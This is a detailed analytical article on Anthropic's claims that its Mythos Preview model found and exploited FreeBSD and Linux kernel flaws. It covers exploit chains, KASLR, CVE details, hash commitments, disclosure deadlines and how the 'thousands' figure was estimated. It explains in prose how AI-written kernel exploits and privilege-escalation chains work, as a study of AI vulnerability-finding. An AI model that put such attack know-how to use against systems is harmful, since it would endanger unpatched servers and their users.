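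The exploit also helped Anthropic judge the flaw's severity. Carlini and colleagues said that from reading the code alone, they might have thought the overflow impossible to exploit, because they would have expected one of FreeBSD's defences to stop it. The model's exploit showed that an attacker could use the overflow to take full control of a server. Without it, the team might have ranked the flaw among its minor findings.

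FreeBSD's advisory credits only "Claude", so outsiders could not tell which model had found the flaw until the launch post named Mythos Preview 12 days later. Even then, the blogger suspected the older Claude Opus 4.6 until Carlini wrote to confirm it was Mythos Preview. Two later FreeBSD fixes have the same credit line. In the forum thread *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, the developer cracauer@ was unsure whether they came from Mythos or a public model. Another participant quoted Colin Percival, who leads FreeBSD's release engineering, asking people who report flaws to say whether they used AI and preferably which model. Percival wanted projects to know what the tools could do so that they could consider using them too.

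### The same flaw with an earlier model

Calif also used Claude to write its exploit, but an earlier model, which Carlini and colleagues identify as Opus 4.6. According to Ryan A., the firm gave Claude the public advisory and had a working exploit about eight hours later. Claude worked for about four of those hours and wrote two exploits with different strategies.

Ryan A. published all 44 prompts. Some were about setting up the test system, and others asked for a better write-up or told Claude to carry on. But several corrected its approach, and one directed it to an existing exploit for ideas. Calif believed this was the first time an AI had both discovered and exploited a remotely accessible kernel flaw, but Carlini's email shows that Mythos Preview had done so at least ten days earlier.

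The blogger sees Calif's result as proof that Mythos Preview's skill was nothing special, and wrongly accuses Anthropic of omitting the result from the launch post. Carlini and colleagues mention it there without naming the firm, and say that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance whereas Mythos Preview did not.

The gap between the two models is hard to measure from this case. Calif's model started with an advisory naming the faulty component, while Mythos Preview had to find the flaw first. Calif did not test how far Opus 4.6 would have got alone, so some of the 44 prompts may have been unnecessary. The task was also fairly easy for a kernel exploit. Carlini and colleagues call their exploit "rather standard", and Ryan A. says a modern Linux kernel would have been harder to attack. The Firefox experiment in the launch post is a better comparison, because both models attempted the same task many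 times.

The blogger also cites tests by the security company AISLE in which small, cheap models detected the flaw. Those tests were about detection, and Carlini replied that Anthropic had presented the FreeBSD case as evidence that Mythos Preview could write exploits.

### Public exploit code and unpatched servers

Calif published its exploit code on 31 March, five days after FreeBSD's patch. A day later, CISA changed the exploitation status in the CVE record from "none" to "poc" (proof of concept), according to OpenCVE's history. By Anthropic's launch, an attacker no longer had to work out an exploit from the patch or from Anthropic's description. Carlini and colleagues published their account only 12 days after the fix, instead of the usual 45, but for this flaw the details probably added little to the danger.

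Public exploit code reduces the skill and time needed to attack unpatched servers. OpenCVE does not show the flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks. Administrators who cannot update immediately can check whether the kernel has loaded kgssapi.ko, because without it the kernel is not vulnerable. A server that relies on Kerberos for NFS needs the module, which is presumably why FreeBSD offers no workaround.

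Other systems that contain FreeBSD's code need their own fixes. *MNBSD-2026-12* (2026), published on 26 March, addresses the same flaw in MidnightBSD, which derives from FreeBSD. TrueNAS CORE, an operating system for storage servers, is less likely to get a fix because its developers have ended support. A user on the TrueNAS forum pointed out in *Vuln in FreeBSD NFS* that it runs on FreeBSD 13.0 or 13.3, both older than any release that FreeBSD fixed. Anthropic traces the flaw to FreeBSD 8.0, so those versions should have it too. The user thought someone could adapt the fix for them but doubted that anyone would.

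## Partly published case: the chains of Linux kernel flaws

One missing length check was enough to take over a FreeBSD server. Linux is usually harder to break, and Anthropic's main claim about it concerned chains, in which an attacker combines several flaws. Anthropic published much less about these chains than about the other three cases because developers had only just fixed some of the flaws and had not fixed the rest.

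### Why one kernel flaw is often not enough

The kernel controls a computer's memory and what each program may do. It keeps the records it uses for this, such as which user started a program, in memory that ordinary programs cannot change. Someone who could alter the right record would control the whole machine.

Carlini and colleagues explain that a single kernel flaw often permits only one forbidden action, such as reading or writing kernel memory, and that neither is very useful alone when all the defences are on. One of those defences, kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR), places the kernel's code and data at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can only write to kernel memory doesn't know where to write. An attacker who can only read it may find out where things are, but can't change them.

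The Linux kernel can randomize where its code and data sit in memory each time the machine boots. An attacker who wants to change a specific piece of kernel data therefore often needs two flaws, one that reveals where the data is and another that allows writing to it. Either flaw alone is usually not enough.

Chains also make it harder to judge how serious a flaw is. A flaw that only reveals an address looks minor, but an attacker may need it to exploit another flaw. Fixing either one stops that exploit until the attacker finds a replacement for the fixed flaw. FreeBSD does not randomise where its kernel loads, which is one reason a single flaw was enough there.

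### What worked and what failed

Carlini and colleagues reported nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview found two, three or sometimes four Linux flaws and combined them into a working exploit. Each exploit gave an ordinary local user full control of the machine. They do not say in the launch post how many separate flaws the exploits used, and that number could be quite small if several exploits shared a flaw.

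The model also found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely. After several thousand scans of the kernel's code, it had failed to exploit any of them, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defences. This is one of the more believable statements in the launch post, because Anthropic had little to gain from reporting a failure. But the result covers only one model over a few weeks, and a flaw that gives an attacker no control may still crash the machine.

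Carlini had used a stronger word, "exploitable", about earlier findings. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes him telling a security conference that he had "a number of remotely exploitable heap buffer overflows in the Linux kernel". Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, credits an Opus model with finding the 23-year-old flaw. Carlini probably used "exploitable" to mean that an exploit ought to be possible, since the more capable Mythos Preview had produced no working remote exploit for Linux by launch day.

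### Why it matters that the attacks were local

A local attacker can already run programs on the machine, for example through an ordinary user account or a malicious app, whereas a remote attacker has only a network connection to it.

Local kernel flaws are most dangerous where strangers share a machine, as they do at universities and web-hosting companies. Intruders can also use them as the second step in a break-in. Suppose an intruder takes over the blog software on a shared web server. The software runs under a limited account, so the intruder can deface the blog but cannot read other customers' files. A local kernel exploit removes that limit. A laptop with one careful user is less at risk, because the intruder would first have to get a program running on it.

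A remote exploit requires no prior access to a machine, so an attacker could try it on every machine within reach. Since Linux runs most of the world's servers, one working remote exploit would have been far more alarming than many local ones.

### What was public on launch day

Carlini and colleagues offered three things in support of the Linux claims. The first was the identifier of a fix, e2f78c7ec165, which they said the kernel developers had made the week before. They did not say which flaw it fixed or which chain had used that flaw.

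Anthropic also published four hashes for analyses it was withholding, which the appendix to the launch post lists as two reports and two exploits. If each report belongs with one exploit, the hashes cover two cases, and Anthropic published nothing that would let anyone check the other chains later.

A separate hash covers a report on a logic flaw in which the kernel deliberately gives ordinary programs one of its own addresses. This undermines the kernel's randomised memory layout without any memory error. Such a flaw could help an attacker locate parts of the kernel in memory, but would not by itself give control of the machine.

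Outsiders could not use any of this to confirm a chain in April. The fix showed only that the developers had changed something, and the hashed files were still secret.

### The two long demonstrations used known flaws

The launch post describes two Linux exploits in detail, which are easy to mistake for the chains. Both exploits started from N-days that other people had found and the kernel developers had patched more than a year earlier. Anthropic picked them from the successes in its test with 100 known Linux flaws. They are therefore evidence that Mythos Preview could write exploits, but not that it could discover Linux flaws.

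Carlini and colleagues presented the published exploits as substitutes for zero-day exploits they could not yet publish. They were less dangerous in one respect, because they needed a network-administration permission that most hardened machines do not grant. The team said it was reporting several zero-day exploits of similar complexity that needed no special permission.

The model may also have read about the known flaws. In a few cases it referred to published guides to exploiting the flaw it was working on. Carlini and colleagues doubted that memory explained the results, because the model's zero-day exploits were just as sophisticated. That argument is reasonable, but it relied on exploits that outsiders could not examine at the time.

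### Two flaws with CVE records

By 2 November, Anthropic had listed two CVE records for the Linux kernel on its dashboard, CVE-2026-31554 and CVE-2026-43074. It describes both as use-after-free flaws, in which the kernel keeps using memory after freeing it, and says both allow local privilege escalation. The details come from two entries in its ledger, *ANT-2026-1BCAFJCC · torvalds/linux* (2026) and *ANT-2026-CM0TCREP · torvalds/linux* (2026).

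| | CVE-2026-31554 | CVE-2026-43074 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the kernel developers | 23 March | 29 March |
| Patch released, according to Anthropic | 11 April | 11 April |
| CVE record published | 24 April | 6 May |
| Details opened by Anthropic | 17 August | 17 August |
| Start of the flaw, according to Anthropic | May 2025 | July 2025 |
| Start of the flaw, according to the CVE record | September 2023 | Version 6.4 (2023) |
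| Flaws used in the reported exploit | One | Three |

CVE-2026-31554 is in the code for futexes, which programs use to wait for one another. The kernel let a program move a waiting task between two futexes with different settings. In *futex*, the note accompanying the fix, Zijlstra (2026) wrote that "Nicholas reported that his LLM found" the problem. The fix makes the kernel refuse the move unless the settings match. Nicholas Carlini had sent a patch written by a language model, warning that he was "way out of [his] depth" on it, and Zijlstra took a different approach.

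Zijlstra committed the fix on 26 March with a credit line that gives Carlini's Anthropic address. Anyone following kernel changes could therefore have learned, 12 days before the launch, that someone at Anthropic was finding kernel flaws with a language model. The note is also firmer evidence of timing than the ledger's hashes. The hashes for both entries are dated March, but the files behind them contain creation dates in May, the same problem as with the FreeBSD entry.

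CVE-2026-43074 is in epoll, which lets a program watch many files or connections at once. The fix delays freeing memory until other parts of the kernel have finished using it. A copy of the fix on the patch archive Patchew has Carlini's sign-off and shows that it was being backported to older kernel versions on 20 April. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-43074* (2026), which reproduces the National Vulnerability Database's list, gives the first fixed releases as 6.6.136, 6.12.83, 6.18.24 and 6.19.14.

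Most people get their kernel from a distribution such as Debian, which has to adopt each fix separately. Debian's *CVE-2026-43074* (2026) lists fixed kernels for its bookworm and trixie releases, and Debian's *CVE-2026-31554* (2026) points to a security advisory for the futex flaw.

### Disagreements about age and severity

Anthropic traces each flaw to a different change than the CVE record does. For the futex flaw, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-31554* (2026) shows that the record starts from the change that first allowed different settings, which Carlini dates to September 2023. He counts the flaw's age from May 2025, when a later addition made the mistake exploitable in the way he describes. The FFmpeg flaw has two ages for much the same reason.

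The epoll disagreement is harder to explain. The fix lists a change from July 2025 as the source of the flaw, but CIRCL's *CVE-2026-43074* (2026), a copy of the record from Luxembourg's incident response centre, gives an affected range that starts from an older one. An administrator should follow the wider range, since updating an unaffected kernel has little downside. Whichever is right, these flaws are much younger than the ones Anthropic showcased in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD.

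Both flaws have a severity score of 7.8, which is rated high. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives that score for the futex flaw in *CVE-2026-31554* (2026). MITRE's *CVE-2026-31554* (2026) bases the score on an attacker who must already be able to run code on the machine but needs no special rights and no action by a victim. CISA's score of 8.8 for the FreeBSD flaw assumes the same privileges and damage, but is one point higher because that attack works over a network.

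Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31554* (2026) gives a lower draft score of 5.5, which counts only loss of availability, such as from a crash. That is probably too low, because Carlini told the kernel developers that his exploit gave him full control of a standard pre-release version of Ubuntu 26.

### Whether these flaws belong to the launch claims

Anthropic has not tied either CVE to the chains it announced in April. Neither ledger entry cites the launch post or includes any of its hashes. The ledger uses longer hashes than the launch post, so comparing the two cannot show whether either CVE was part of the chains. The commit number in the launch post differs from those of the original fixes for both flaws, but this does not rule out a connection, because a fix gets a new number when developers copy it to an older kernel version.

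The entries do not identify the model either, crediting only "Claude". By contrast, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-14WRNADB · torvalds/linux* (2026) labels a flaw in the kernel's file-sharing server, which Anthropic reported on 5 March, as a Mythos Preview discovery.

The futex flaw is a poor match for the chains because Carlini's exploit needed no second flaw. The epoll flaw is a much better match. Carlini reported it nine days before the launch, with an exploit that combined it with two other flaws to give an ordinary user full control. That exploit may well be one of the nearly dozen chains, but this is an inference from the dates and the description.

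If this was also the chain that Anthropic called patched in its announcement, it was not yet fully patched, because by Anthropic's own dates the epoll patch came out four days after the launch. But Carlini wrote on 29 March that a fix for one of the three flaws had already gone in, and Anthropic may have considered the chain patched once one part no longer worked. He also noted that another flaw could replace at least one of the three.

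The August entries support the April claims by describing zero-day exploits that needed no special permissions, but they do not include the exploit programs. Carlini wrote that he did not fully understand the epoll exploit, though he could easily verify that it worked. The kernel developers' fixes show that the flaws were real, but not how reliably the exploits worked. No outside security firm has rated either flaw in the ledger.

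In *The epoll uaf*, the independent researcher guysrd describes a failed attempt to exploit the epoll flaw on a Pixel 10 phone. This does not contradict Carlini, who tested a different system, since exploits often depend on how a particular kernel was built. It does suggest that an exploit that works on one Linux machine may not threaten all of them.

### A second flaw in the same code

The epoll code contained another serious flaw. According to Security Affairs' *Bad Epoll Flaw Gives Attackers Root Access on Linux and Android*, the researcher Chung found that this flaw also gives an ordinary program full control, with an exploit that worked in about 99% of attempts on the systems tested. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-46242* (2026) dates the CVE record to 30 May.

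Security Affairs attributes the first epoll flaw to Mythos and writes that the model missed the second. Anthropic's entry does not confirm which model found the first. That model's report and the resulting fix left a similar flaw in place nearby.

### Other Linux findings

Some of Anthropic's Linux findings have weaker evidence. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV · torvalds/linux* (2026) describes a fault in the kernel's network file-sharing code, based on reading the code. Nobody had yet reproduced the fault on a running system, but the entry links to a kernel fix.

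Other findings came too late to support the launch claims. *RefluXFS* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the security company Qualys used Mythos Preview to find a nine-year-old flaw in the XFS file system after joining Glasswing in June. On 12 May, Carlini reported a privilege-escalation flaw that affects kernels from version 5.7 onwards. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-PVD37V09 · torvalds/linux* (2026) dates the patch to the same day. He had used the flaw to gain full control on versions of Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, Rocky and Alpine, a wider range than he reported for either flaw with a CVE record. Anthropic's ledger lists no CVE number for this flaw, so a count based only on the dashboard's CVE records would omit it.

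## Findings withheld at launch and what has been opened since

The launch post contains 15 hashes, including the four for the Linux chains. Each is the fingerprint of a file that Carlini and colleagues held on 7 April 2026 but did not want to publish while attackers could still use the flaw. They accepted that claims about unnamed software are hard to verify, and published the hashes so that readers could hold Anthropic to account later.

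### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different string. Carlini and colleagues used SHA-3-224, a public standard whose output is 56 characters long.

Suppose a baker has invented a plum cake and wants to be able to prove in October that she had the recipe in April, without letting rivals see it before then.

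1. In April, she saves the recipe as a file and runs it through a free hashing program, which gives her 56 characters.
2. She prints those characters in the local newspaper and keeps the file to herself. Her rivals learn only that she has a file of some kind.
3. In October, she publishes the file.
4. Any reader can run the same program on the file and compare the result with the April newspaper. If all 56 characters match, this is the file she had in April. If she has changed two eggs to three in the meantime, they will not match.

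Anthropic cannot prepare two reports with the same SHA-3-224 hash and choose later which to publish. The function has 2^224 possible outputs, and finding two files that share one would take about 2^112 attempts, a 34-digit number. Outsiders cannot run the function backwards to recover a report from its hash. They could hash guesses until one matched, which would work if the file contained only a small number, but nobody could guess a whole vulnerability report word for word.

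A hash does not show when it was created, so proof of its date has to come from a dated publication, such as a newspaper. Anthropic's 15 hashes have strong evidence of their date because they appeared in a widely read post on launch day.

A matching hash would not show that the flaw described in a file is real or serious, or that Anthropic discovered it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this limit by noting that their files could be empty. Readers can rule that out, because an empty file always has the same SHA-3-224 hash, which begins 6b4e0342, and none of the 15 hashes begins that way. But a page of nonsense would also pass this test. Even after Anthropic opens a file, somebody has to compare it with the software or the developer's advisory to judge whether the flaw was real and how serious it was.

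### What Anthropic committed to

Eight of the 15 files are proofs of concept (programs or inputs that demonstrate a flaw), and the other seven are written reports. Carlini and colleagues categorized the files in an appendix and briefly described most of them in the post.

Two files hold exploit chains for web browsers. Carlini and colleagues described one chain that let a malicious website read data belonging to another site, such as the visitor's bank. Another started from a web page and ended with the attacker writing to the operating system's kernel. The model alone found the underlying flaws and built the first stage of these exploits. Staff then worked with it to make the exploits more severe.

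One file concerns a virtual machine monitor, the software that lets several virtual computers share a physical machine and keeps them apart. Cloud providers depend on this separation because their customers do not trust one another. The flaw let a malicious virtual computer, or guest, write into the host's memory. Carlini and colleagues thought this would easily crash the host, but Mythos Preview failed to build a working exploit. They called the monitor "memory-safe", meaning its programming language normally prevents such errors. Such languages still let programmers bypass the protection where code must deal directly with hardware, and the flaw was in one of those places.

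Six files concern local privilege escalation. Four are for the Linux chains, and the other two are a report and a proof of concept for a FreeBSD flaw separate from the one Anthropic explained at launch.

The appendix also lists a way past a smartphone's lock screen and a remote attack that crashes an operating system. Both came from Anthropic's offline work on closed-source software, in which the model first reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled program and then searched it for flaws.

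Three reports describe flaws in cryptography libraries, which other programs use to encrypt data and check identities. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the flaws were in how the libraries implemented the algorithms and could let an attacker, for example, forge certificates or decrypt communications. They added that one of the three, a critical flaw in certificate checks, had become public that morning. The last file is the report on the Linux logic flaw that reveals a kernel address.

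If each privilege-escalation proof of concept belongs with one of the reports, the 15 files cover 12 findings. Anthropic was claiming thousands of findings at the time, so even if every file matched, that would confirm very little of the total.

### When the files were due

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the file once disclosure was complete, and no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after they reported the flaw to the affected party. If Anthropic reported a flaw on 7 April 2026, the file was due by 20 August. Files on flaws it had reported before the launch were due earlier.

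Anthropic did not give report dates for the hashed files, and it may have sent some reports after the launch. Carlini and colleagues wrote, for instance, that they were "in various stages of reporting" more flaws to FreeBSD. A report sent on 1 May would move the limit to 13 September. For a file to still be within the limit on 5 December, Anthropic would have had to report the flaw on 23 July or later, at least three and a half months after announcing it. Practically all the files should therefore have been open by 5 December.

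Elsewhere in the post, Carlini and colleagues committed to releasing the Linux logic flaw "once it has been patched", and the two closed-source findings once the developers had dealt with them, without naming a date. Taken alone, those sentences would let Anthropic withhold a file for as long as a developer failed to fix the flaw. But the general promise covers every hash in the post, so the 135-day limit should apply to these files too.

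### What has been opened

On 17 July, all 15 hashes in the launch post were still unlinked plain text. This broke the promise only if Anthropic had reported one of the flaws before 4 March, in the first days after its staff got the model.

The evidence for the period after the August deadline is weaker. Anthropic's dashboard of 2 November described many findings but matched none to a launch hash. Anthropic had promised to put the links in the launch post, so their absence from the dashboard does not prove that the files are still closed. None of the 15 is confirmed to have been opened, and whether Anthropic met its deadline is uncertain.

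| Category | Files | Project named by Anthropic | Opened? | Date opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser exploit chains | 2 | None | Not confirmed | None known |
| Virtual machine monitor | 1 | None | Not confirmed | None known |
| Local privilege escalation, FreeBSD | 2 | FreeBSD | Not confirmed | None known |
| Local privilege escalation, Linux | 4 | Linux kernel | Not confirmed | None known |
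| Phone lock-screen bypass | 1 | None | Not confirmed | None known |
| Remote crash of an operating system | 1 | None | Not confirmed | None known |
| Cryptography libraries | 3 | None | Not confirmed | None known |
| Linux logic flaw | 1 | Linux kernel | Not confirmed | None known |

### Patched flaws in similar software

Developers have since fixed several flaws that Anthropic reported in the same kinds of software. Anthropic has listed these flaws on the dashboard but has not connected them to the launch hashes, so none counts as a match.

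Firecracker is an open-source virtual machine monitor from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a user with full control of a guest virtual machine could crash the Firecracker process and might, under further conditions, run code on the host. The faulty component is off by default, and the flaw affected no AWS service. AWS thanked Anthropic for reporting the flaw and announced the fixed versions, 1.14.4 and 1.15.1, on the afternoon of 7 April. That day, Carlini and colleagues described a flaw they had found in a virtual machine monitor as unpatched.

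The flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, affected how it checked certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. A program trusts a short list of "root" certificates from the outset and uses them to check all others. OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, traces the problem to version 3.11.0. Botan checked whether a certificate had the same name as a trusted root, and the same key identifier if it had one, but not whether it was the same certificate, so a fake certificate could pass as a root. OpenCVE's *Botan has a certificate authentication bypass due to trust anchor confusion* (2026) lists 3.11.1 as the fixed version and scores the flaw's severity at 9.3, or critical. Claude had rated it high, one step below critical.

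Anthropic lists CVE-2026-5194 in wolfSSL, another cryptography library, as a critical flaw that let an attacker forge certificates for any host. The forgery involved ECDSA, a common digital signature method. The flaw is one of 13 wolfSSL CVE records on the dashboard, which cover 12 findings. Several of the others also concern forged signatures or faulty certificate checks.

The later FreeBSD finding has two CVE numbers, CVE-2026-5398 and CVE-2026-6386. Anthropic describes it as local privilege escalation and rates its severity high. It combines a use-after-free flaw in the terminal-handling code with a fault in the code that manages the kernel's memory tables.

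Only the hashed files can confirm which of these flaws match the hashes. The Botan record appeared on launch day, and its title describes a bypass of certificate authentication, much like the cryptography flaw that Carlini and colleagues said had just become public. But the wolfSSL flaw also defeats certificate checks, and Anthropic rated that one critical. The FreeBSD match is no more certain, because the team was reporting several flaws to that project at the time.

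### Hashes in the ledger

Anthropic's ledger, which came after the launch post, has its own hashes for thousands of findings. Anthropic computes each hash from a structured file with the finding's title, project, description, severity ratings and other details. The ledger's hashes are 128-character SHA-3-512 hashes and cannot be compared with those in the launch post.

Anthropic reveals each finding in the ledger in stages. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, readers see only the hash and a date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. Readers can then download the file and check its hash. Anthropic's rules forbid deleting a hash. If Anthropic retracts a finding or edits its details, it marks the old entry as withdrawn, so a withdrawn entry does not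 necessarily mean the finding was false.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* is an example of a fully opened entry. Carlini told the project that a language model had found the flaw and that he had validated it himself. Botan's developers acknowledged the report on 27 March, the day it arrived, and released a patch on 6 April. Anthropic opened the entry on 2 June, 67 days after the report.

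As with the FreeBSD and Linux entries, the file behind the hash contains a creation date in May, which is later than the commitment date (28 March in this case). Anthropic explains on the dashboard that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. The hashes in the launch post are better evidence of what Anthropic knew on 7 April, provided that Anthropic publishes the files behind them.

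### Why the deadlines are hard to reconcile

In addition to the promise in its launch post, Anthropic has a general disclosure policy with its own time limits. Garrity criticised the policy in June in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written for the security company VulnCheck. He quoted Anthropic's aim to share details after 90 days or after a patch, "whichever comes first". Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. It could also give a maintainer who was making progress a 14-day extension, and change deadlines in extenuating circumstances. Garrity concluded that the actual deadline was hard to work out.

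He has a point. Suppose Anthropic reports a flaw on 7 April and the maintainer releases a patch on 1 June.

- Under the "whichever comes first" rule, Anthropic should publish details on 1 June.
- The 45-day wait would delay them until 16 July.
- Anthropic's May update, which set the limit at 90 days from the report or about 45 days from the patch, whichever is sooner, leads to 6 July.
- The launch post would allow Anthropic to wait until 20 August.

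The two sentences Garrity quoted are consistent if "details" means a short notice to users and "full technical details" means the complete analysis that follows later. Anthropic probably intended this, since users need to know about a patch before they can install it, but readers have to infer it. The launch post's limit also makes sense if a developer needs all 90 days to produce a patch and users then get the full 45 to install it. A 14-day extension would move the limit to 3 September for a flaw reported on launch day. However, Carlini and colleagues wrote "no later than" and made no allowance for extensions.

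Anthropic's practice has also varied. It opened the Botan entry 57 days after the patch and the FreeBSD entry 75 days after the report. It opened the entries for the two Linux flaws with CVE records 147 and 141 days after its reports, which would have exceeded even the 135-day limit had it applied to them. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the delay. Its current policy allows a longer wait when a patch is unusually complex to install or affects unusually many systems, which describes the Linux kernel well.

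When Garrity wrote, ten findings in the ledger had passed 90 days without publication, and another 168 were due to reach 90 days within a month. He saw that month as a test of whether Anthropic would follow its own policy. He also noticed that the ledger did not include the FreeBSD flaw from the launch post, though it does now.

### The shorter limits from January 2027

Anthropic has responded to the pressure on its timetable by shortening it. Its post *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), dated 16 November, sets the new limits. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, attributes the change to the growing chance that someone else will find the same flaw with AI. IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports Anthropic's argument that the old 90-day limit was based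 on the assumption that a flaw would stay private for a long time and that two researchers would rarely find the same one.

Garrity had already seen this happen with a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. The security company AISLE had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

| | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for publishing details | 90 days | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others |
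| Usual wait after a patch before full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Extension for a maintainer making progress | 14 days | 14 days |
| Flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Maintainer does not reply: Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | After 30 days | After 15 days |

Under these rules, a flaw's severity will decide whether the maintainer has 30 days or 45. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about the severity, Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's rating. Anthropic also expects to negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws that can't be fixed without changing a technical standard, according to IT之家.

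The new policy does not resolve Garrity's complaint. Anthropic still aims to share details when a patch comes out and still plans to wait before publishing full technical details, but it does not explain how the two kinds of detail differ.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic has made a separate arrangement for older high and critical flaws that passed the old 90-day limit without being published. Maintainers will get another 30 days, and from 1 January 2027 Anthropic will begin publishing the flaws that still have no patch. Garrity had feared in June that reports would outlast the limit. Users of the affected software may now learn about a flaw before an update is available.

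## How the figure of "thousands" was estimated

The 15 hashed files cover about a dozen findings, and the published cases add only a few more. Anthropic extrapolated its figure of thousands from the findings people had checked.

### The 198 reports checked by launch day

By the launch, Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of the reports (about 176) and were within one level in 98%. In the other 2%, about four reports, the ratings differed by at least two levels (critical versus medium, for example).

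Carlini and colleagues projected that if these results held for the remaining findings, Anthropic had found more than a thousand other critical flaws and thousands of others that deserved a high rating. They did not say how many findings the model had rated at each level, so readers could not repeat the calculation. Anthropic's announcement did not mention that the projection depended on these results holding for the remaining findings.

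Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected in its headline that the claim relied on "just 198 manual reviews". The problem with the sample is that Anthropic sent the most severe findings to reviewers first instead of picking reports at random. A random sample of 198 would have been large enough, because the agreement rate for all the findings would then probably be within five percentage points of 89%.

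Agreement on severity also does not show how often the model reported nonexistent flaws. Bruce Schneier and David Lie made this point in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security ten days after the launch, noting that similar models that catch nearly every real bug also report plausible flaws in correct code.

### The larger sample in May

On 22 May, Anthropic published a fuller set of numbers, from scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

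- The model had reported 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
- Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. Six outside security firms did most of this work, and Anthropic did a small part itself.
- They judged 1,587 of the 1,752 to be real, or 90.6%.
- They confirmed 1,094 as both real and high or critical, or 62.4%.

Anthropic then applied the last rate, 62.4%, to all 6,202 findings the model had rated high or critical. This gives about 3,870, which Anthropic described as "nearly 3,900".

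Reviewers had already confirmed 1,094 of these. The other 2,780 or so are an estimate of the serious flaws among 4,450 findings that nobody had yet reviewed. The projection leaves out the more than ten thousand flaws that Anthropic's partners had found in their own software. It also leaves out the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, a few of which may be more serious than their ratings.

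### Why 89% and 62.4% differ

The 89% is the share of reports to which the contractor and the model gave the same severity level, including reports that both rated low. The 62.4% is the share of the findings the model rated high or critical that were real and that the reviewer also rated high or critical.

Suppose the model reports ten flaws and rates five critical and five high. Reviewers reject one as false, lower three to medium, lower one from critical to high, and agree with the other five ratings. Six of the ten succeed by the May measure, which still counts the flaw lowered to high, but only five succeed by the launch measure, which requires the reviewers' rating to match the model's.

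The May measure is therefore the more lenient one in this example, and the definitions alone cannot explain why the launch figure was so much higher. If the model rated every finding high or critical, every exact match stays high or critical, so the rate of exact agreement cannot exceed the share of findings that stay high or critical. In May, that share was 69% of the real findings (1,094 of 1,587), far below the launch figure of 89%.

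Either the 198 reports included many that the model had rated medium or low, or they were better than later ones, or their reviewers were more generous. The first explanation fits poorly with Anthropic's practice of sending the most severe findings to reviewers first. In any case, the 89% figure poorly predicted how many high and critical ratings reviewers would uphold.

### What counted as real in November

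By 2 November, Anthropic had 37,966 candidates. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, a true positive rate of 94.2%. These totals cover every severity level and include findings by other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview. The most comparable rate from May is 90.8%, or 1,726 of the 1,900 findings that outside firms had reviewed by then, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

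Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the firm decides that the bug is real. This includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will not fix, perhaps because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic says it includes these bugs because the firms decide before the maintainer has seen the report.

That is a reasonable way to measure whether the model invents bugs, but it is less useful for measuring how much the search achieved, since a project may already know about a real bug. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 findings that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic describes the true positive count as only one proxy for impact and considers patches more reliable, though slower to appear.

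VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions how the rate could rise to 94.2% while the ledger listed about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. It takes the duplicates as a sign that others had found the same flaws first.

Anthropic uses "duplicate" in two senses. In the true positive rate, it means a bug that somebody had already reported. On the ledger, according to Anthropic's glossary, it means the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The ledger duplicates are therefore neither false alarms nor other people's discoveries, and withdrawn entries are not necessarily false alarms either.

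More than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries are duplicates, which matters because an estimate of how many flaws exist should count each one once. The ledger showed only two duplicates in September, so Anthropic made its May projection before most of this clean-up.

The 94.2% figure also does not cover the 3,225 findings that Anthropic had sent straight to maintainers without an outside check, some at the maintainers' request. Anthropic warns on the dashboard that these may include false positives.

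### Whether the reviewed findings resemble the rest

In May, about 92% of candidates had not been through outside review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviewed in October, which puts the unreviewed share near 79%. By November the share had risen to 83%, or 31,590 candidates, as the model was again producing candidates faster than people could check them.

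In the May figures, the reviewed findings were far from a random sample. The model had rated roughly nine in ten of them high or critical, compared with 27% of all candidates. Reviewers had checked 28% of the high and critical candidates and only about 1% of the others. According to Help Net Security, the software supply chain company Echo concluded that the 90.8% may reflect little more than the quality of the best candidates.

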